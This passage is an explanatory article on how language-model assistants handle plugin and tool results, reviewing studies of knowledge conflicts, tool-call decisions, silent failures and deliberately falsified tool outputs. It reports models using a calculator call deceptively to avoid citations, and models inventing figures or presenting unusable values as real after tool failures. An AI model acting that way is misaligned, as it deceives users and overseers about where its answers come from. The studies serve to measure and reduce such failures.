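A positive α shifts answers toward memory and a negative one toward the context. On one set of questions, a positive α raised the share of answers Gemma-2-9B gave from memory from 32.8% to 80.9%. For Qwen3-8B the share rose only from 46.5% to 54.6%, though a negative α raised its context answers from 36.7% to 56.0%. The direction also helped the models use retrieved documents and long chat histories, so it seems to capture something more general than a choice between two capital cities. It is still a crude control, because it can move the model toward the context even when the context is wrong.

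The wording of the question can also determine whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open models and confirmed that larger ones rely more on memory. How often a country appears in the training text no longer mattered in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because those models had seen even the rare countries often enough. Changing how the prompt asked for the capital, while keeping the same false statement, shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points according to the paper's main text, or 80 according to its abstract. One of the two wordings in that extreme case was "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

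All these experiments used open models, most with fewer than 15 billion weights, because the method requires access to the model's internal numbers. None examined the models in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The basic operations are probably the same there, since those models also predict tokens with attention. But the open models varied so much in where the result competes with what the model learned in training, and in which usually prevails, that the experiments can't establish either for a commercial assistant.

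### How training teaches a model to use results

In the first stage of training, the model already learns to do a good deal of copying from earlier text, because a name or figure that appears early in a document often recurs later. Developers then train it further on using tools.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) was an early example of a model that answered questions using a web browser. Contractors demonstrated the task and compared answers. A model learns from demonstrations to predict what a person would do next, and comparisons let the developer reward the kind of answer people prefer. Both methods pass on the contractors' habits, so if the contractors seldom questioned a web page, the model would have few examples of doubt to learn from.

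*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned which tool to call, when to call it, what inputs to supply and how to use the reply, from only a handful of demonstrations for each tool. The model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools into ordinary text. The procedure kept a call for training only if having the reply made the text that followed easier to predict. A reply that contradicted the text would usually fail this test, so the training examples were mostly cases in which the tool had helped.

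Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) sets out a typical arrangement. The model goes through the usual loop of calls and results until it gives a final answer. The reward R depends on whether that answer matches the correct one, and training adjusts the weights to increase the average reward:

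J(π) = E[R(y)]

where π is the model and *y* is the full sequence of calls and results. Nothing in the formula refers to how the model weighed a result against its memory. The model will tend to learn whatever treatment of results paid off with the tools it had in training. If those tools were right 99% of the time, a model that always copied the result would collect nearly all the available reward, and the training would put little pressure on it to notice the other 1%.

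Faults in the training setup can distort this further. *CacheRL* (2026), which trains small models on stored tool replies, describes a case where the model makes a sensible call but no suitable reply is stored. An ordinary reward can then penalize the model for the missing data. CacheRL adjusts the reward according to how well the stored reply fits. Without such a correction, a model could learn to avoid a good tool.

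These accounts are academic, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published how often the tools used to train their models returned wrong data, or what reward a model received for spotting it.

Training after the first stage can make a model rely more or less on what it memorized, as Fouilhé and colleagues found by comparing models before and after this later training. In Mistral's Ministral-3 models, the instruction-trained versions gave the memorized answer 20.9 percentage points more often than the versions with only first-stage training, while the versions trained for step-by-step reasoning gave it 5 points less often. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, later training reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points. Two assistants could therefore treat the same tool result quite differently because of how their developers trained them after the first stage.

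### What a good merge would do

Probability theory offers a standard for judging these choices. Suppose that a model's memory gives answer A a probability of 0.90, answer B 0.05 and all other answers together 0.05, and that the plugin returns B. How likely B is now depends on two facts about the plugin. One is *h*, the chance that it returns B when B is correct. The other is *f*, the chance that it returns B when something else is correct. Bayes' rule combines them:

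P(B | plugin returns B) = 0.05 × h / (0.05 × h + 0.95 × f)

If the model gives answer B a 5% chance of being correct and a plugin then returns B, the updated probability depends on how reliable the plugin is. If the plugin returns B 95% of the time when B is correct and 1% of the time when B is wrong, the probability that B is correct rises to 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0095), or about 83%. If those rates are 70% and 15%, it rises only to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.1425), or about 20%.

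| Plugin | Answer A | Answer B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, B by mistake 1% | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| Right 70% of the time, B by mistake 15% | 76% | 20% | 4% |

The model's memory and the plugin's reply are the same in both cases, but the assistant should give B in the first and stay with A in the second. In the second case, it should ideally also mention the disagreement or consult another source.

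The rule is easier to see using odds. From memory alone, the odds of B are 1 to 19. The plugin's reply multiplies them by h/f, which is 95 for the good plugin and about 4.7 for the poor one. B becomes the more likely answer only when h/f is above 19.

A plugin's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine how likely B is to be correct. Suppose the plugin that is right 95% of the time always returns B when it is wrong, perhaps because B is an outdated value still in its database. Then *f* is 5%, h/f is 19, and the chance that B is correct is exactly 50%. Repeated errors like this are more damaging than scattered ones, because a scattered error would rarely be B.

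The calculation also shows why plugins are useful for prices. The model's training gives it little basis for predicting Friday's rate at Casa Exemplo. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 100 prices, and the plugin is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other 99. The price the plugin returns then has a 70% chance of being correct, which is just the plugin's accuracy, because the model has no useful memory to combine with the result. For a capital city or a well-known date, what the model learned in training should count for much more.

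A second source should count only if its errors are independent of the first source's. If another plugin of the poorer kind also returned B, the chance of B would rise from 20% to about 53% if the plugins' errors were independent, but should stay at 20% if the second plugin resold the first one's data.

How much weight the model should give a tool's result depends on how reliable the tool is, and the model rarely has that information. The entry that describes a tool to the model has no standard field for an error rate, and the "tool" label on a result doesn't indicate whether its figures are correct. The model may have learned in training that calculators are more reliable than web pages, but it is unlikely to have learned anything about a particular travel company's database.

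### How models have measured up

Research on this question began before ChatGPT had plugins. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues took passages that supported an answer and replaced the name that answered the question with another of the same type. They found that models often gave the answer they had learned in training instead of the one in the altered passage.

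Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were incoherent. For example, a passage changed to name "London" instead of "Washington D.C." as the US capital may still mention the Washington Monument, which could reveal the change. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and the model ChatGPT used at the time, and cited the 2023 plugins as one reason for the study.

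The researchers first asked each model a question with no outside information and had it write its answer and supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept only the cases in which each passage clearly supported its answer and the model gave the same answer again when shown its own background text. For GPT-4, this left 9,544 questions about people, places and works. Finally, the model had to choose between its first, remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The researchers then calculated a memorization ratio, the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered and opposing answers.

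The models mostly kept to their memory, as Longpre's had, when a name was swapped in an existing passage. They mostly followed the passage instead when it was fluent and written from scratch. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that they followed the new passage 96% of the time. But when Xie and colleagues supplied both a passage that agreed with the models' memory and one that contradicted it, the models favoured the one that agreed.

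Some of this fits the Bayesian standard, since garbled text suggests an unreliable source and a passage that agrees with a well-founded memory deserves extra weight. But fluency is poor evidence of truth when any language model can produce it. For example, one passage in the study, written in good English, gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. The 96% also overstates how far the passages convinced the models, because the models had instructions to answer from the evidence provided. GPT-4 had answered only 50.8% of these questions correctly from memory, so switching to the opposing answer was sometimes an improvement.

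These findings are hard to apply to a plugin's reply. The line `"price_eur": 128` is neither fluent nor garbled, and it has no surrounding sentence that could reveal an error.

In Wu, Wu and Zou's *ClashEval* (2024), models were less likely to accept a wrong figure if it was far from the truth or if they had given their own first answer a high probability. Both effects are in the direction Bayes' rule implies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found much less sensitivity to the model's certainty. Four of its five models followed a single contradicting source 97% to 100% of the time when certainty was low, and still 94% to 99% of the time when it was high. The two results may be compatible, since confidence can make little difference in a model that follows nearly every passage.

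Other departures from Bayes' rule are harder to defend. Irrelevant text should not change a model's answer, but the same 2026 paper cites an earlier experiment in which an irrelevant passage made six models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases. Repeating a statement should not change the answer either, yet *Task Matters* (2025) treats repetition as a way to make models rely more on the context, and warns that this does harm when what the model learned in training is more reliable.

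That paper also found that conflicts hardly affect performance on tasks that need little outside knowledge but considerably worsen it on tasks that need a lot. On this evidence, listing the hotels in a tool result should be safer than judging which neighbourhood suits a family. The paper also cautions that researchers often use a language model to grade the answers, and what that model learned in training can bias its grades.

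### Disagreements between tools and memory

Most of these experiments put a passage straight into the prompt. Cheng and colleagues looked at tools specifically. They define a tool-memory conflict as any question *q* for which

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where f(q) is the model's answer from memory and f(q; T) its answer with a set of tools T. No one planted any errors. The researchers took standard test questions, mainly in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and asked each one twice, with an instruction to use only memory or only tools. They discarded responses that disobeyed. Their seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. The figures are percentages of all questions:

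| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

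When GPT-4o's answer with tools differed from its answer from memory, the tool answer was right about half the time, the memory answer about a fifth of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. Including the questions where both answers were right, GPT-4o scored 81.4% with tools and 76.9% from memory, a smaller gain than one might expect.

Tools lowered the scores of the last four models in the table. QwQ's fell from 54.5% to 26.7%. The tools themselves are unlikely to have been wrong so often, since the stronger models did well with them. The weaker models probably chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong inputs or misread the reply. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to size and suggest a threshold of about 70 billion weights. But the two models with 8 billion weights are also tuned for calling tools, and QwQ is a reasoning model, so they differ from the stronger models in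 more than size.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between its answer from memory and the tool's when the two disagreed. GPT-4o kept a wrong answer from memory 41.9% of the time when the tool was right, and accepted a wrong answer from the tool 41.7% of the time when its memory was right. By these figures, it chose correctly in about 58% of the cases where one of the two answers was right. Always taking the tool's answer would have been correct in 73% of those cases, and would also have improved the results of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen-2.5, whose memory was the better source, did slightly better by choosing for itself than it would have by always following either one. These comparisons are rough because the paper's formula for how often a model trusts a wrong tool contains an error, and only the accompanying text makes clear what it measures.

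Warning GPT-4o in the prompt to watch for misinformation barely lowered its rate of disagreement, from 14.1% to 13.8%, while giving it additional retrieved documents lowered the rate to 11.5%. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, since two answers can match and both be wrong.

The paper reports that 49.8% of all test cases showed a conflict on average, but this headline figure needs correcting because the seven totals in its table average about 40%. Even 40% is a poor guide to assistants in general, because the three weakest models account for most of it. In the rows for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the cases with and without conflict also add up to less than 100%. Discarded responses might explain the gap, although the other five rows add up to 100%.

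A deeper weakness of the method is that the researchers told the model to use only its memory but could not check that it complied. Removing the tools would have ensured that it did. A model can also give two different answers to the same hard question without using a tool, because the software picks tokens partly by chance. Some of the 14.1% may be this variation, and a second run from memory would have shown how much. In their work on falsified results, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They ran each question three times with no tool and credited the model with knowing the answer only if it was right at least twice.

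## Errors when the plugin works correctly

Even if the travel company's server has the right price for every room in Lisbon, the answer in the chat can still be wrong. The model has to call the service, pick the right tool, write a query that matches what the user meant, and use the reply correctly.

### Deciding whether to call

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) describes a case where GPT-4 should have called a plugin but didn't. The question was when one bank account would overtake another that paid less interest but received a deposit every year. GPT-4 had the Code Interpreter plugin, which runs Python, and a few lines of code would have given the answer. It worked through the years in prose instead and got the answer wrong. When it had the Wolfram Alpha plugin, it used the plugin for the calculation and got the answer right.

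A model can also decline a request without calling its tool. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of good and bad tool calls for training models, includes a request for the weather in Tokyo. Granite-4.0-350M, a very small IBM model, had a weather tool but replied that weather data were unavailable.

The opposite error is making an unnecessary call. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that a preview version of the Tamil language model of that name searched Wikipedia when a user typed "hi", and made needless calls for 176 of 209 opening messages. GPT-4 also made an unnecessary call in one of Davis and Aaronson's physics problems, where it sent Wolfram Alpha the formula "F = m*a; F" and got back "a m".

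Unnecessary calls take time, can cost money, and fill the context with text that may distract the model from a correct answer it already had. A model can also make such calls as a pretence. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for a behavior named "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classes as deceptive.

### How well models judge the need for a tool

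A model clearly needs a plugin to look up tonight's hotel price but not to reword a paragraph. Whether it needs a calculator for a long multiplication depends on the model, so recent studies define the need for a tool separately for each model.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran every question ten times with no tool available. Their definition is

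need(x) = 0 if the model answers question x correctly in all ten runs, and 1 otherwise.

They then gave four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether each model called the tool. The table below, calculated from their counts, shows needless calls as a percentage of the questions the model could reliably answer alone, and missing calls as a percentage of the questions on which it needed help.

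| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missing | Facts: needless | Facts: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 24% | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 70% | 34% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 74% | 21% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 75% | 17% | 74% |

Every model skipped more than half of the tool calls it needed, except Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. But a model counts as needing a tool even if it was right nine times out of ten without one, so some of the missing calls would have made no difference. All four models are also far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

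Needing help doesn't guarantee that the tool will provide it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore also measured a call's utility, the difference it makes to the score:

utility(x) = score with the tool − score without it

In one test, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a web search improved 44% of the 350 answers that had room for improvement but made 32% of the other 150 worse.

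GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could decide for itself, it searched for 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85. If it had searched only where searching helped, it would have searched for 39% of the subjects and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 thus searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong subjects.

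The 0.94 figure probably overstates what better decisions could achieve. It uses the better of two scores for each subject, chosen after the fact. GPT-5.5's answers vary by chance from run to run, so picking the better of two runs would raise the average even if searching had no effect.

Individual calls show a similar mixture. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked a model that answers questions about pictures for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The remaining 78.3% had no immediate effect, although some may have helped with a later step. Some of the harm came from tools that returned wrong results.

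Models may be able to make better decisions about when to call tools without being retrained. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers before the model writes anything. Across six models, it separated questions that needed a tool from those that didn't with a score of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guiding the models with this signal cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

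Cheng, Fan and colleagues found a similar signal, which was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic. Most of the errors they traced occurred between the signal and the action. But a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model never uses, so these findings don't establish that the models "already know" when to call a plugin.

### The wrong tool and the wrong query

Suppose the user in Lisbon asks what Casa Exemplo costs with tax, and the model calls `search_hotels` again instead of `get_total_price`. The plugin correctly returns the price before tax, 128 euros, but that doesn't answer the user's question.

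*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) sorts the unnecessary calls of several image-reading models by type. Choosing the wrong tool was the largest remaining problem for every model. Models also sometimes call tools that don't exist. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long office-style tasks, most models succeeded less often when they made more of these calls or more calls that failed to run. The link was strongest for GPT-5. However, a hard task could cause both the errors and the failure.

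The model can also choose the right tool but have it run the wrong procedure. For a problem about a very unlikely event, GPT-4 had Code Interpreter simulate random trials and count how often the event occurred. If an event happens once in a billion trials, a simulation of a million trials will almost always count zero occurrences.

A query can fail because of a single word. In another example from *TOUMAII*, the tool would have accepted "Lisboa", but the model sent "Lisbon", then sent it again after the tool replied that it did not recognize the name.

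That tool returned an error, but *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found commercial services that return an empty list when they don't understand a term. One people-search service found 28,417 vice presidents at companies of a certain size when the query used "vp", and none when it used "vice_president". The empty list gave no sign of whether the service had misunderstood the term or there were no matches.

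The team then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with live services. One input, for a person's department, accepted at least 18 terms, but its description gave only one, as an example. The models guessed sensible words such as "engineering", and all 88 attempts failed. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the input schema, none of 89 attempts failed. The models could already write the query, and the company that runs the service could have fixed the problem by publishing the accepted terms.

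In 41% of the 94 conversations that ended with an empty reply, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it gave an invented figure. One model answered from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". In 11 conversations the model tried another term first, but it never found the right one. The authors are affiliated with Monid, the company they used to reach the services, though it's hard to see how these results would favour it.

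An incomplete list of options can cause a less visible error. Another service described the condition of a car as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars, which a dealer has inspected. When asked for certified cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts. The reply contained real cars at real prices, but many were presumably not what the user wanted.

### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter

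The best-known early test of plugin queries is now mainly of historical interest. Between June and August 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson gave 105 high-school and college-level science and mathematics problems to GPT-4. They wrote all the problems for the test, although a web search would have found the answers to a few. One run used the Wolfram Alpha plugin, which does symbolic mathematics and looks up scientific data, and another used Code Interpreter. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time.

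In September 2024, Davis gave the same problems, without either plugin, to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*).

| Problems | Number | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary calculations | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation needed | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
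| Calculations of some natural interest | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would have scored about 22.6 on the second set. Davis and Aaronson warned that the scores mean little in themselves, because they had chosen the problems to suit their own tastes. They were confident that the plugins made GPT-4 much stronger, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone, so the scores don't measure the improvement.

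Their main concern was "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 could not phrase a problem in a way that got a useful reply. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped without an answer, although it could give the date without plugins. In a gravity problem, the plugin returned the correct distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed in eight calls to convert it to astronomical units.

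In a probability problem, Wolfram Alpha correctly returned an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in its numerator and denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate the fraction's value and did not request a decimal, so the user got no benefit from the correct answer.

These striking failures were less common than mistakes in understanding or analyzing the problem. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored zero on 23 of the 32 arbitrary calculations, and Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those zeros to such mistakes. If the model sets up the wrong triangle, for example, the answer will be wrong even though the plugin calculates the side length correctly.

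o1-preview was better at working out what to calculate, which helps explain why it did so much better without a plugin. The problems had been online for a year by then, so it might have seen some answers in training, but Davis doubted that this had much effect. (His count of correct answers for the second set may be one too high, since he reports five wrong answers but lists six.)

One of o1-preview's errors shows that lookups are still useful. When asked how many total lunar eclipses occurred between Jules Verne's death and the first moon landing, it listed dates that it attributed to a NASA web page, but these were unrelated to the dates on that page.

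OpenAI has released several generations of models since o1-preview, so problems at this level should now be even easier. Models from 2026 can also operate far more specialized scientific software than GPT-4 had access to. Some of their remaining errors have little to do with science.

### Correct results that the model leaves unread

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Each of the 158 multiple-choice questions described a simulation and asked for one quantity from it, such as the acidity after a certain reaction. The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit. No model scored above 46.2% without the simulator, so the models had to run it to get most questions right.

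PHREEQC writes long reports, sometimes more than 800,000 characters. In one condition, the host pasted the report into the context, shortened to 100,000 characters if necessary. In the other, it saved the report as a file and gave the model a table of contents from which it could open individual sections. Many hosts now handle long tool results in a similar way to save space in the context.

The table of contents lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9. It made almost no net difference for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

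PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could find out where the answers went wrong by running all 11,007 of the models' simulations again. For each question with a numerical answer, they checked whether the model had computed the right value, whether that value had then entered its context, and whether the model had answered with it:

| Model and form of the report | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Answered correctly, if seen |
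|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, pasted | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2, pasted | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4, pasted | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

Multiplying across a row gives the share of questions on which the model computed the right value, saw it and used it. For GPT-5.2 this is

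The product is about 60% with the report pasted in (0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953) and about 47% with the table of contents (0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824).

Lucky guesses accounted for part of the difference. The simulations were about as good in both conditions, and nearly all of the loss came after them. GPT-5.4 lost answers at the same points, but it also computed the right value more often with the table of contents, which hid the loss in its overall score.

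The cause was a second file, which a model can tell PHREEQC to write with quantities the model chooses, given to more digits than in the report. With the table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and usually answered from the second file. Sonnet did this much less often.

In one question the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last two digits, and chose 2.750. In cases where cutting off digits gave a wrong option and rounding gave the right one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option 26 times out of 35, and Sonnet once out of 35. Other answers were wrong because the model's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question.

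Telling the models how to round did not help. They left the report unopened about as often as before and still cut off digits in about 70% of the cases where it mattered. Telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the problem, and once they had seen the value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to the accuracy it had with the pasted report, while GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its loss.

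The researchers also stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful run and continued from that point under both conditions, to rule out any effect of the simulations. The table of contents still lowered its score by 9.4 points.

The size of the loss depends on the questions. Few people would mind a pH of 2.750 instead of 2.751, and a test with widely spaced options would have missed most of these errors. Taking a value from the wrong file is more serious when the files contain different quantities. A model using a plugin would make a similar mistake if it answered from its own notes without opening the file that contained the full result.

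### When a plugin is down

Plugins also fail outright. On 12 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) said that new connections to Microsoft services might be broken and that the tools were "not working as expected". If someone asked ChatGPT that afternoon to summarize a document stored with Microsoft, it might not have been able to reach the file. The notice doesn't describe ChatGPT's answers, so it isn't evidence that the assistant answered from memory instead.

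Models generally detect a failure when they receive an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models carried out multi-step tasks while the test software made one tool call fail. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong.

A brief timeout had no clear effect on the outcome because the tool worked when the model tried again. When a tool disappeared, models reached the same result as in a trouble-free run only 39.9% of the time, while two trouble-free runs matched 63.3% of the time.

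After noticing the error, the model can report the failure, try another source, or answer from memory. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using a search tool that covered 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 557 questions, they removed every passage that contained the answer and had the tool reply that it had found no reliable results, so any correct answer had to come from the model's memory.

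Two Qwen models nearly always said they didn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 34% of one set of questions and 80% of the other. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so only about 3% of the time. They answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43%. Telling them beforehand to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence worked better than the tool's message, but raised the share of such answers to only about 17%.

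When a search fails, an assistant can reasonably answer from memory if the fact is well known and it tells the user that the search failed. If it doesn't tell them, the user is left believing that the answer came from the plugin. Chandradevan and colleagues found that recent Claude models readily fall back on memory, but the study scored whether the answers were right and did not measure how often the models disclosed the failure.

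With private data, the model has no useful memory to fall back on. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking for details such as the balance of a fictional bank account, using a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool's reply was marked as an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the study's standard instructions. When the reply was marked "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The study counted an answer as dishonest if it presented the unusable text as the balance, so not all of these answers contained an invented number that could fool a user.

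In the same study, none of the standard instructions in nine software kits for building assistants covered what the model should do when a tool fails. Dishonest answers across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when one added sentence required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models tasks they could complete another way if a tool failed. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, even though the error message was clear. Sethi's team left their model no alternative, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake while looking for one.

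Incomplete data caused the most trouble, with confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, all of them correct. The model added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

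## What happens when a plugin returns something false

Suppose the travel company's database still holds an old price for Casa Exemplo, so its server returns 95 euros when the room now costs 136. The reply has the right format and no error message. The model has no reliable memory of Friday's price, so it will almost certainly give the user the wrong one. But if a plugin returns the wrong date for a famous event, or the wrong answer to a short calculation, the model may have learned enough in training to catch the error. Most experiments on false tool results test cases like these.

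### How Yang and colleagues falsified tool results

In a September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second model that summarizes documents, and a Python code executor. For each tool, they started from an accurate result and changed only the part that affected the answer.

The search test used 418 factual questions. The models wrote their own queries and could search any number of times. Before the results reached the model, another language model rewrote them to support a false answer the researchers had chosen in advance. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The misplaced answer was "11", the correct answer to a different question in the set. The invented answer was the name "Teslan Fengrave".

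The rewriting also removed the true answer. If none of the results addressed the question, the rewriting model added the false answer to the most relevant result. Searching again could not correct the error, so only the assistant's own knowledge could contradict it.

In the summary test, the models had to summarize three named documents. They could request a five-sentence summary of each from the second model, but it did not give them the source text. The 45 documents were well-known scientific papers, nineteenth-century novels, and papers published after the models' training ended. The researchers either replaced a main claim in a summary with a false one or added a false claim and left the rest unchanged. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper behind the design of current language models, described a design that used convolution, an older technique, instead of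 attention.

The code executor test used 300 arithmetic problems with one operation each. After the model's program ran, the test software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor fixed for that problem. For small errors the factor was between 1.01 and 2, so a true result of 100 might come back as 130. For large errors it was between about 2 and 101. The software also reversed the sign in half the problems. Running the program again gave the same wrong number.

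Yang and colleagues report an adoption rate and an override rate. The adoption rate is how often the falsehood appeared in the final answer when a tool result contained it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without a tool. A model that doesn't know an answer has little choice but to take the tool's, so the override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust.

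### How often the falsehoods reached the answer

The figures are percentages, averaged over the 14 models:

| Tool | Falsehood | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search | Invented answer | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Web search | Misplaced answer | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Summaries | Claim replaced | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Summaries | Claim added | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor | Small error | 35.5 | 33.5 |
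| Code executor | Large error | 24.5 | 22.7 |

When search results supported a plausible falsehood, the models repeated it in more than half of the cases where they could answer correctly on their own. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

Every model often repeated false results from at least one of the three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated plausible but false search answers least often, and still did so 41.1% of the time. Muse Glimmer 30B repeated only 4.9% of the small calculation errors but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the code executor, yet gave the executor's wrong number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

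The models caught errors more often when the calculation was easy to check. They adopted 13.0% of small errors in addition and 57.1% of those in logarithms. Errors with the wrong sign were also easier to catch, since two positive numbers obviously can't have a negative sum. The models adopted 14.7% of errors when the software reversed the sign and 56.3% when it didn't.

The main test left out the most capable models, so Yang and colleagues gave four of them 90 of the search questions with plausible false answers:

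| Model | Adoption | Override | 95% interval for override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5 to 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6 to 54.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6 to 54.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8 to 46.8 |

These models did better than the average of the 14, but they still repeated about half of the falsehoods. The intervals are too wide to rank them. The override rates also use a looser standard than the main test, because a model counts as knowing an answer after one correct attempt instead of two out of three. All four models are older than ChatGPT's current ones.

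### Longer tasks and combined tools

Because people often ask assistants to do more than look up a single fact or work out a sum, Yang and colleagues also ran smaller tests with harder tasks. The override rate for search was 47.3% on questions that required two to four linked facts, and the rate for the code executor was 21.4% on mathematical word problems.

The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from multiple-choice questions about long texts, where the model could read only a report from the second model and the researchers had altered one decisive sentence. This figure needs some caution because some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. The models averaged 40.3% without the report, while random guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that guesses every time will get at least two out of three attempts right on about 16% of questions.

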